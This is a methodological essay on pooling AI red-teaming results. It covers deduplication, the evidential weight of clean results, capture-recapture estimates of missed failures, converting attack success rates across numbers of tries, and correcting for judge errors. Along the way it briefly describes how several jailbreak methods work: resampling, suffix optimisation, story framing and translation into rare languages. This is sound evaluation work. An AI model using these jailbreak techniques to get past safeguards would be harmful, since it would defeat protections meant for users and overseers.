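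Severity ratings are hard to combine. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* calculates severity from the type of goal and a score for how fully the model complied. Two evaluators who use different judges could therefore give the same failure different severities. The register should keep both ratings, with the scale each evaluator used, instead of averaging them.

Evaluators can estimate search effort from their logs if nobody kept timesheets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a bounty programme for jailbreaks, divides time into short intervals and counts a red teamer as active in every interval in which they sent at least one query. The researchers chose the interval length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey. They acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimated total too high.

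### Merging duplicates

Someone has to remove reports that don't belong in the register before the findings are merged. The bounty programme kept 85 of the 113 reports it received. It dropped 17 as not applicable, 9 for attacking the wrong domain and 2 because the sender had submitted a newer version. In the Windows study, 276 of 334 reports passed review, and 28 of those 276 were duplicates.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws, describes a careful procedure for merging findings. The researchers first split any report that contained several claims and linked each claim to the original report. They then matched the claims to a reviewed list of known flaws, with a separate decision on ambiguous cases, an independent review of the source code and a practical test of whether the flaw was real. They counted the flaws in each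 report with a "one-fix" rule, which groups claims by the repair they need. This rule is close to Li and colleagues' definition of a new failure as one that existing mitigations wouldn't address.

Separating failures by the repair they need takes more judgment for a language model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, so flaws with different repairs are easy to separate. Retraining a model might stop fifty unrelated failures at once, but they should still be listed separately. The people who merge findings therefore need to agree on what counts as one repair, such as making the model verify a sender's identity before it discloses an address.

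*SoK* (2026), a review of how developers handle bugs in operating systems, notes that merging reports of different bugs hides a distinct bug, while failing to merge duplicates wastes effort and inflates the count. For repairs, a wrong merge is usually worse, because a developer may fix one problem and close an entry that contained two. If reviewers are unsure, they can keep the entries separate and mark them as possible duplicates. They should also keep the original reports so that they can undo a merge.

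Rejected reports can also be worth rechecking. In the harness study, the models reviewed their own reports and rejected 1,350 of them. The researchers checked these independently and added 27 findings to the confirmed list.

Anyone who publishes totals from a register should state what each total counts. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, reports 77 test configurations that triggered a flaw, but these involved only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. Either figure could be reported in a summary as "the number of failures".

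### What clean results add

A register should also include searches that found nothing. Kaur's analysis, a single-author preprint from July 2026, shows how much these searches can add, although its failure rates are assumed rather than measured. The preprint comes from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, but Kaur claims no mathematical novelty and traces the central formula to a 1983 medical paper, so readers can check the arithmetic without trusting the source.

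Kaur's ratio of 0.77 for 520 clean prompts, from the comparison of failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, is one case of a general formula. If the true failure rate is either p₁ or a lower rate p₀, the likelihood ratio for zero failures in n independent tests is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. For exactly one failure in n tests, the ratio is (p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹. These are the results for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, if the lower rate is half the higher one.

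| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

In the first row, a single failure is evidence that the model is relatively safe, because a 1% failure rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. A reproduced failure still proves that the model can fail, but it may also suggest that the model fails less often than feared. For rarer failures, a clean result is such weak evidence that a register should record it mainly as an upper limit. No failures in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174.

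If several evaluators' tests are independent and measure the same failure rate, the likelihood ratios from their clean results multiply, so the bits of evidence add. Two teams that each ran 520 different prompts without a failure would provide 0.75 bits in favour of a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%. Three such teams would provide 1.13 bits, enough to more than halve the odds of the higher rate.

Evaluators with different methods rarely measure the same rate, so Kaur replaces p₁ and p₀ with the chances that a particular procedure would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If an expert's campaign would succeed 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% against the acceptable one, a single unsuccessful campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If the second figure were 85%, the same result would give about 0.6 bits. The whole campaign counts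 as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the expert adapts each prompt to the previous answers.

Few evaluators could supply these numbers today. To estimate the 90%, they would have to run the campaign on a reference model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting success rate. Kaur also leaves open how to combine different types of evidence, such as red teaming and studies of a model's internals.

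### Shared prompts and shared blind spots

If A and B run the same 520 prompts on the same system, B's clean result adds little to A's beyond showing whether the model's answers vary from run to run. Similar prompts cause a milder version of this problem. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of paraphrases and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation for clean results.

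*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies a similar correction to jailbreaks. It lists the techniques that each jailbreak combines, leaves out those that all the jailbreaks use, and measures the overlap between each pair as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. If ten equally weighted jailbreaks each share half of their remaining techniques with each of the others, every pair has an overlap of one third, and the ten count as 2.5 distinct attacks. A combined register could use the same calculation across evaluators if they all describe their techniques in the same way.

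Evaluators can write entirely different prompts and still miss the same failures. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on 265 code changes known to have introduced a security flaw. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. If their mistakes had been independent, all eight would have missed about 1 flaw in 5,000. They all missed 23, or about 1 in 12. Someone who multiplied the likelihood ratios from the eight models' results would have been almost certain that those 23 code changes were safe.

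Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the flaws were unusually hard to find, whether the judge was too strict about them or whether the models shared training data. They studied code review rather than red teaming, but automated red teams that use related models could easily have the same problem. Adding people to the search may help more than adding another model. In *PROBE* (2026), the bugs found by one run of an AI agent overlapped far more with those found by other runs of the same agent than with those human maintainers had fixed. Across 28 types of bug, the median ratio of the first overlap to the second was 6.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

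### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between evaluators' lists can also provide an estimate of how many failures they all missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. This technique is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

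where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of entries they share. A found 10 distinct failures, B found 15, and 5 appear on both lists. B therefore found half of A's failures. If A's list is a fair sample, B probably found about half of all the failures, which puts the total at 10 × 15 / 5 = 30. A and B together found 20 of them, so about 10 remain.

The estimate depends heavily on who decides which failures match.

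| Matcher | Shared failures | Distinct failures found | Estimated total | Estimated still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 | 17 | 19 | 2 |
| Original count | 5 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Strict | 2 | 23 | 75 | 52 |

Different ways of matching failures across the two lists change the number of distinct failures only from 17 to 23, but they change the estimated number still unknown from 2 to 52. If the lists shared no failures, the formula would give no finite estimate. Even with perfect matching, chance makes the estimate uncertain. Five shared failures on lists of 10 and 15 give an estimated total of 30, with a 95% interval from about 21 to 73. That interval is too wide to support a claim that two-thirds of the failures are known.

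More than two lists give a better picture. The statistician Anne Chao's estimators use the number of failures that appear on exactly one list, f₁, and on exactly two, f₂. For k lists with S distinct failures, a common version is

N ≥ S + [(k − 1)/k] × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Many failures found only once suggest that many others were missed. Suppose C also removes its repeats and has 17 distinct failures. The three lists together contain 26, of which 14 appear on one list, 8 on two and 4 on all three. Chao's formula estimates the total as 26 + (2/3) × 14²/16, or about 34. This is a lower bound because some failures may be much harder to find than those that evaluators found once or twice.

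Good–Turing estimation, a related method that I. J. Good published in 1953, predicts how likely the next test is to reveal something new. This chance is approximately the share of tests whose result has occurred exactly once. A's 12 successes came from 10 distinct failures, so 8 or 9 of those failures occurred only once. A's next attempt therefore has a roughly 2% chance (8/400 or 9/400) of revealing a new failure. Since A's overall success rate is 3%, most of its next successes would probably be new failures, and A has good reason to continue. B's totals aren't enough for this calculation, because 30 successes from 15 distinct failures could mean that anywhere from 0 to 14 of the failures occurred only once. B would have to record how often it found each failure.

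This 2% is approximate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good–Turing for a different purpose, quotes a general guarantee on the method's error. For 400 attempts at 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 26 percentage points of the true value. The margin is this wide because it has to hold for every possible mix of failures, including the worst ones. Actual errors are usually much smaller.

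### From software testing to AI

Software testers have already adopted these methods. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats bugs and other program behaviours as species and each test input as a randomly caught animal. The inputs come from a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates huge numbers of them. Testers can then estimate how many behaviours they haven't seen, how much longer they would have to test to see more, and the risk that a vulnerability exists when they have found none.

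Fuzzers don't sample at random. AFL, for example, builds on inputs that have already led to new behaviour. Böhme tested two estimators and one extrapolation method on six programs over a combined 8.2 months and found that they still had fairly low bias, which decreased as AFL generated more inputs. This is encouraging for red teaming, since red teamers also build on what has worked. But a fuzzer generates far more inputs than the few hundred attempts in A's and B's reports, so the estimators probably wouldn't work as well there.

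Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate based on the overlap between AI red teams. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) apply the same statistics to related problems. The first estimates how many theorems a language model knows, and the second looks at which conditions are too rare in a machine-learning system's data.

The closest application is by Li and colleagues, who calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next use of an AI system will reveal a new kind of failure. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the limit remains valid if developers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as it is low enough. Li and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. The chance of finding a new kind was initially about 15%, and it took 3,045 sessions on average to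 establish that it had fallen below 10%.

Li and colleagues' method needs sessions drawn at random from expected use, or from a source whose difference from expected use is known. Red teamers deliberately choose unusual attacks, and nobody knows how often real users would try them. The method also covers only a single stream of tests, so it doesn't use the overlap between teams.

### How the estimates go wrong

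The Lincoln–Petersen formula assumes that the two evaluators searched independently, that every failure was equally easy to find, and that the system stayed the same. When one of these assumptions is false, we can often predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

If evaluator B reads evaluator A's report before starting, or both use the same attack software, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of how many failures remain will be too low. The estimate will be too high if they divide the work, with A looking for leaks and B for fraud, because their lists will overlap too little. Coordinating like this is sensible for finding failures, but it makes the overlap useless for estimating how many remain.

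Unequal difficulty usually makes the estimate too low, because both evaluators tend to find the easy failures. Suppose there are 60 failure modes, 20 easy and 40 hard. A finds 40% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, while B finds 60% and 7.5%. On average, A finds 10, B finds 15, and about 5 are on both lists. These are the numbers in the original example, so the formula would give 30 when the true total is 60, even though the two searches were otherwise independent.

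Yang and colleagues' data allow a direct test, because the true number of flaws is known. The table applies the formula to pairs of searches that used the same or closely related models. (One of Anthropic's runs covered only 260 code changes.)

| Searches | Found by each | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 and 148 | 144 | 206 | 208 | 265 |
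| GPT-5.6 sol without and with OpenAI's security plugin | 148 and 126 | 117 | 157 | 159 | 265 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without and with Anthropic's security software | 192 and 212 | 181 | 223 | 225 | 260 |

Each estimate implies that the two searches missed only about 2 flaws, whereas they actually missed 59, 108 and 37. Less closely related evaluators should do better, but *PROBE* suggests that the problem extends beyond a single model. When GPT-5.6 Luna missed a bug in all nine runs, another model found it 5% of the time, compared with 87% when Luna found it in all nine. If all bugs had been equally easy to find, the figure would have stayed between 12% and 17%.

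Changes to the system often raise the estimate instead. Suppose there are 30 failures, A finds 10, and the developer fixes 5 of these before B starts. If B finds half of the remaining 25, its list will have about 12.5 failures, including about 2.5 of A's. The formula then gives 10 × 12.5 / 2.5 = 50, although there were never more than 30. False findings also raise the estimate. If 2 of A's 10 failures were judging errors that B could never have found, removing them would lower the original estimate from 30 to 24.

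These errors can also cancel out, so a plausible estimate isn't necessarily sound. Evaluators using capture-recapture should test the same, unchanged version of the system, keep their findings private until they finish, and reproduce them before comparing lists. They should then report the estimate under several rules for deciding which findings match. If the searches were independent but some failures were harder to find than others, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

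### Failures outside every search

None of these methods can count failures that the evaluators had no chance of finding. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected useful prompt fragments from online searches, a language model's suggestions and automatically improved prompts, then used Chao's estimator to estimate how many they were missing. They stress that the estimate covers only fragments those sources might still produce, not those that other methods could find.

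The same limit applies to a register. If A and B test the model only in English, the overlap between their lists is evidence only about failures in English. Their lists could be nearly identical, and the estimated number of undiscovered failures close to zero, while the model fails constantly in Telugu. A low estimate also doesn't mean that little harm remains. Li and colleagues note that their limit doesn't account for how harmful each failure is, so one very rare failure could matter more than all the others together.

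Evaluators also have to limit the comparison to what they both tested. Suppose A tested everything B did, plus email, and 4 of A's 10 failures involve email. Only the other 6 belong in the formula, so the estimate for what both tested falls from 30 to 6 × 15 / 5 = 18. The 4 email failures stay in the register, but because only A tested email, the evaluators can't use overlap to estimate how many more there are. If neither evaluator tested voice calls, the register should list voice calls as untested.

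## Whether different evaluators' success rates measure the same thing

A register can list A's 3%, B's 15% and C's 45% in separate rows without anyone deciding how the rates are related, but anyone who wants to compare or pool them has to decide. In a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a clinical trial. A trial's survival rate is an estimate for a wider group of patients. It would be invalid to compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after an old one, however many patients took part. People often make this kind of mistake when they compare attack success rates.

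### What a success rate estimates

An ASR is likewise an estimate of something beyond the attacks in the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues define that quantity with three elements:

- a success criterion, which determines exactly which answers count as undesirable
- a distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests that the tested ones represent
- the attack conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change, and how many tries the attacker gets

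The true success rate is the probability that an attack meets the evaluator's success criterion, given the evaluator's distribution of goals and the conditions the attacker works under. Two measured attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if the true rates behind them are comparable and each ASR validly measures its own true rate. More attempts don't help meet either requirement, because they only reduce the error due to chance.

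The choice of requests alone can make a measurement invalid. Chu and colleagues tested 160 supposedly harmful requests in 16 categories and reported that political activities had the highest success rate, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's usage policy. They concluded that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many only asked whether the model was able to do something. The high rate was therefore weak evidence that the models broke the policy.

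The difficulty of the goals also varies between categories, and evaluators rarely calibrate it. If B's success rate is higher for privacy than for fraud, B may have written easier privacy requests. A crosswalk can't correct this, because two evaluators can agree on what "fraud" means and still choose goals that differ widely in difficulty.

### One try or hundreds

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B-chat, compared with 31% for an existing method, GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates were measured differently. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues sampled 8 answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising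 one for the judge to assess. GCG adds a string of characters to the request and refines it over 500 steps, but the judge assessed only one answer per request, generated from the final version.

With 392 answers, even a very weak attack looks strong. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore poor evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better method. Judging 392 of the 500 versions that GCG produced along the way could have made the comparison fairer.

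Repeating a request can succeed nearly as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each at a very high level of randomness. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests, compared with the 31% that Chu and colleagues had reported for a single answer. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The judges weren't identical and some of the requests were harmless, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Llama 2 is also an old model, and these percentages are no guide to how current ones behave, but the number of answers sampled can affect the success rate of any model whose answers vary.

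Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same effect at an ordinary level of randomness. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one answer per request, none succeeded under any of three judges. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 50% under the judge with the most detailed criteria and about 42% in an informal manual check.

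Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On another small model, Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 answers per goal, while DeepInception, which embeds the request in a story, succeeded on 32% with one answer per goal. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks up to five answers per goal, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the change. They ran each experiment only once.

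### Converting C's rate

C's 45% is a rate over ten tries, while A and B made single attempts. If every try on a goal has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Setting this to 0.45 with K = 10 gives p = 1 − 0.55^(1/10), or about 5.8% per try. C's per-try rate would therefore be less than half of B's 15%, although C's 45% looked three times as high. Converting A's and B's rates to ten tries gives the same order, with 26% for A, 45% for C and 80% for B.

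This conversion works only if all goals are equally hard. The table shows three different sets of 100 goals, each of which would give C an expected 45 successes within ten tries.

| C's goals | Success rate on one try | Successes ÷ attempts, if C stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 succeed 5.8% of the time | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 50 succeed 20.6% of the time, 50 never do | 10.3% | 6.3% |
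| 45 always succeed, 55 never do | 45% | 7.6% |

If some goals are harder than others, C's single-try rate must be higher than 5.8%. Repeated tries add little for goals that nearly always succeed and nothing for those that never do, so the first try must account for more of the 45%. C's single-try rate could be anywhere from 5.8% to 45%, and we can't tell from the published figure whether it is above or below B's 15%. B's success rate over ten tries could likewise be anywhere from 15% to 80%.

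Dividing C's successes by its attempts doesn't solve the problem. C makes one attempt at an easy goal but all ten at a hard one, so hard goals account for most of its attempts. In the last row, C succeeds on 45% of first attempts but only 7.6% of all attempts.

A log of C's tries would show how many of the 100 goals succeeded on the first try. Dividing that number by 100 gives the single-try rate, whatever the mix of goals and even if C's red teamers changed their approach on later tries. The estimate would be imprecise, since 10 first-try successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%.

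With the number of successes for each goal, a statistician can also estimate the rate for other numbers of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameter α determines how fast the remaining goals fall as tries increase. Going from n tries to a larger number N gives approximately

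ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.4, a value that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, C's 45% after 10 tries would become roughly 78% after 100. If all goals were equally hard, C's rate after 100 tries would be 99.7%. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were wrong by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, making random changes to the text was less successful than a competing attack after one try but more successful after 15 tries. The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is reasonable for automated sampling but not for a person who learns from each refusal.

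*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every try succeeds, rather than at least one, which measures how reliable the attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but would succeed on all ten only 35% of the time.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the evaluators have agreed on the criterion, the goals and the number of tries. Their judges will still make mistakes. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share a of all attempts, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − a). Together,

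expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

This equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a. Subtracting FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR gives the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges, using human-labelled answers to estimate the error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires a judge that does better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR.

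Suppose B's judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. B's corrected rate is then

(0.15 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 11.8%

In B's 200 attempts, that means about 23.5 real successes. The judge would count about 21 of them and wrongly count about 9 failed attacks as successes, for a total of 30. A's judge must be different. With an FPR of 0.05, it would count about 20 false successes in 400 attempts even if the model never failed, but A reported only 12 successes. The formula would give A a rate of −2.4%. A clearly negative rate suggests that the error rates are wrong for the data.

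The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's errors. If B's FPR of 0.05 came from 5 mistakes on 100 failed attacks, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. B's corrected rate would then lie between about 5% and 15%, and this range doesn't account for chance variation in B's 200 attempts or in the TPR estimate. With so few attempts, B could have people read every answer instead. The correction is more useful for automated red teams with tens of thousands of answers.

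Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 tries each, even if every attack failed. If C used B's judge, ten tries per goal would produce at least one false success on 40% of goals, close to the 45% that C reported. If all goals were equally hard, correcting for that judge's errors would lower C's success rate per try from 5.8% to (0.058 − 0.05)/0.85, or 0.9%. These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent, and fewer goals would have false successes if the errors kept falling on the same few goals. An evaluator who makes several tries per goal should therefore correct the rate per try before calculating the rate per goal, or measure the judge's errors on whole goals.

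### Eight judges on the same answers

A judge's error rates also depend on what it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, so the expected measured success rate is 60%. On the other, those rates are 76% and 16%, so the expected measured success rate is 46%. Overall accuracy, which studies often report, would not reveal this difference in error rates.

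In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, two of the eight judges disagreed on which of two models was weaker. The judges scored 520 answers from Llama 2 and 520 from Llama 3, all responses to GCG attacks. The human annotator counted 4.2% of the Llama 2 answers and 5.0% of the Llama 3 answers as successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Six judges put the models within one percentage point of each other, but the HarmBench classifier counted more successes for Llama 2, and OpenAI's moderation tool counted more for Llama 3.

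The published counts are detailed enough to work out both judges' error rates against the human labels.

| Judge | Model | Answers counted as successes | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 | 23 (4.4%) | 17/22 = 77% | 6/498 = 1.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3 | 10 (1.9%) | 10/26 = 38% | 0/494 = 0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 2 | 18 (3.5%) | 7/22 = 32% | 11/498 = 2.2% |
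| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 3 | 40 (7.7%) | 6/26 = 23% | 34/494 = 6.9% |

Combining the two models to estimate OpenAI Moderation's errors gives a TPR of 27% and an FPR of 4.5%. Correcting with these figures turns 3.5% and 7.7% into −4.8% and 14%, which are further from the human labels than the uncorrected rates. Using separate error rates for each model gives 4.2% and 5.0% again, but this is guaranteed here because the error rates come from the same labels. Only one person made those labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than as the truth.

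*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can mislead badly when the judge is poor. The study uses exam questions, but the same mathematics applies to red teaming. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Estimating the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

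Fiedler therefore recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system, and the difference between systems, before relying on any correction. Even when that difference is small, a comparison based on a shared correction can still be wrong. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind.

Evaluators who test the same model also need separate estimates of their judge's error rate, because filters, system prompts and attacks all affect the kind of answers the judge scores. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a model judge with detailed criteria counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.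 A refusal-phrase judge might work well enough for an evaluator who attacks in English but be useless for one who attacks in Zulu. Even if two evaluators use the same judge, each should have people label a sample of the answers it collected.

### Judges in automated scanners

Many organisations get their success rates from scanners, programs that send large sets of known attacks to a model and score the answers automatically. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the scanner Garak on 25 categories of attack. They ran it three times on each of three models, Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category and randomness set to zero, and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's own judges, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, scored each answer, and so did a judge based on Grok-4.1.

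The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in the Misleading category. These figures don't translate directly into differences in attack success rate. Two judges can disagree on twenty answers and still report the same rate if each counts ten as successes that the other rejects.

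Erez and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.2, check the verdicts in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of answers and the Grok judge on 89%, though Garak's judges did better in four categories. Replacing the judges in only a few categories raised the scanner's overall agreement to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan. A majority vote of three model judges was slightly worse than the Grok judge alone. These figures depend on GPT-5.2, which agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200 answers. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 wrongly counted the answer as a success.

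The study also reports that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. That range comes from adding and subtracting the rate at which the Grok judge disagreed with GPT-5.2 in each category. Success rates would shift that much only if all the disagreements went in one direction, so the actual shift may be much smaller.

### Differences of definition

An error rate can only be measured against a criterion. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two of Wan and colleagues' judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as a parody. All four may have applied their own rules correctly. Other verdicts were clearly mistakes. For example, OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

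The same judge can differ from a human label for both reasons. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the responses that the annotator labelled as successes, and 23 of these answered requests for misinformation, a category it does not have. It therefore has a low true positive rate by Wan and colleagues' criterion, but most of those 23 may not be misses by its own.

The correction uses a judge's count to estimate the success rate under the human labellers' criterion. If A's labellers count only answers that could cause real harm and B's count any answer that complies, the two rates will measure different things even after both are corrected perfectly. The evaluators can choose one criterion and label a sample of both sets of answers under it, as in the earlier example where A's rule halved B's successes. This gives B a new rate under A's definition but doesn't make its original 15% wrong.

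An evaluator can tell the two problems apart by rereading the disputed answers against its own written criterion. The disagreement is an error if the evaluator decides its judge was wrong, and a difference in definitions if it stands by the verdict. The 97% disagreement in Garak's Misleading category looks more like opposite rules than many separate mistakes, because reversing one judge's verdicts would make the two judges agree almost perfectly.

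Checking whether success rates measure the same thing requires written criteria for success, which many studies don't have. In Wan and colleagues' review of 76 papers, only 5 developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model, and 23 gave none, with some papers in more than one group. The cutoff on a rating scale is also part of the definition. When one judge rated answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

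### What an evaluator has to publish

Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is often impossible to repair a comparison afterwards without detailed logs. An appendix by Nguyen and colleagues lists the records that others would need in order to check and repeat an evaluation. Converting one evaluator's success rate into another's terms requires fewer records.

| Record | What it makes possible |
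|---|---|
| Written success criterion, with any cutoff | Separating differences of definition from errors |
| Goals, or at least their source, categories and method of selection | Reweighting the rate to another mix of goals |
| System version, settings and filters, and what the attacker could see or change | Checking that the attack conditions match |
| Each attempt's goal, try number and verdict | Calculating the rate per try or per goal |
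| Stopping rule, and how the evaluator chose which answers to judge | Interpreting the log of attempts correctly |
| Judge's version and instructions, and its counts of right and wrong verdicts on a labelled sample of the evaluator's own answers | Correcting the rate for the judge's errors |
| Results for the unmodified requests with the same number of tries | Separating the effect of the attack from the effect of repetition |

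The labelled sample needs separate counts for each system and each main type of attack. It should also include enough failed attacks to estimate the FPR, because when successes are rare, a small error in that estimate can outweigh all the real successes. Little of this requires an evaluator to release dangerous material. If code numbers replace the goals, the log of attempts contains no harmful text, and C could use it to publish its first-try success rate without revealing any prompts.

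## How reliably people and models can match findings

Complete logs can make two success rates comparable, but someone still has to judge whether A's leak to a supposed administrator and B's leak to a supposed delivery driver are the same failure, and someone else might judge differently. Usability researchers, who watch people use software and list the problems they run into, face the same difficulty and have studied it in experiments.

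### The evaluator effect

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped test sessions and together found 93 problems. Only 20% of the problems (about 19) appeared on all four evaluators' lists, while 46% (about 43) appeared on just one. Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93. No problem made all four top-ten lists, so counting only the serious problems would not have removed the disagreement.

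Evaluators who work under similar conditions find substantially different sets of problems, which is known as the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies of three methods: watching users think aloud, walking through a task step by step, and checking an interface against general principles. The average agreement between two evaluators who applied the same method to the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. No method was consistently better than the others, and both novice and experienced evaluators showed the effect.

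Researchers usually calculate this kind of agreement by dividing the number of problems that both evaluators found by the number that at least one found. The result depends on how findings are matched as well as on what each evaluator found. A and B have 10 and 15 distinct failures, and if 5 of them match, their agreement is 5/20, or 25%. With the same two lists, the lenient matcher from the capture-recapture example would give 8/17, or 47%, and the strict one would give 2/23, or 9%.

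### Experiments on matching

Hornbæk and Frøkjær studied the matching step in two experiments published in 2008. In one, 50 novice evaluators ran usability tests and then compared the problems they found, both individually and in teams. Ten experts in human–computer interaction independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. Individuals, teams and experts produced evaluator effects of similar size, but they fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar.

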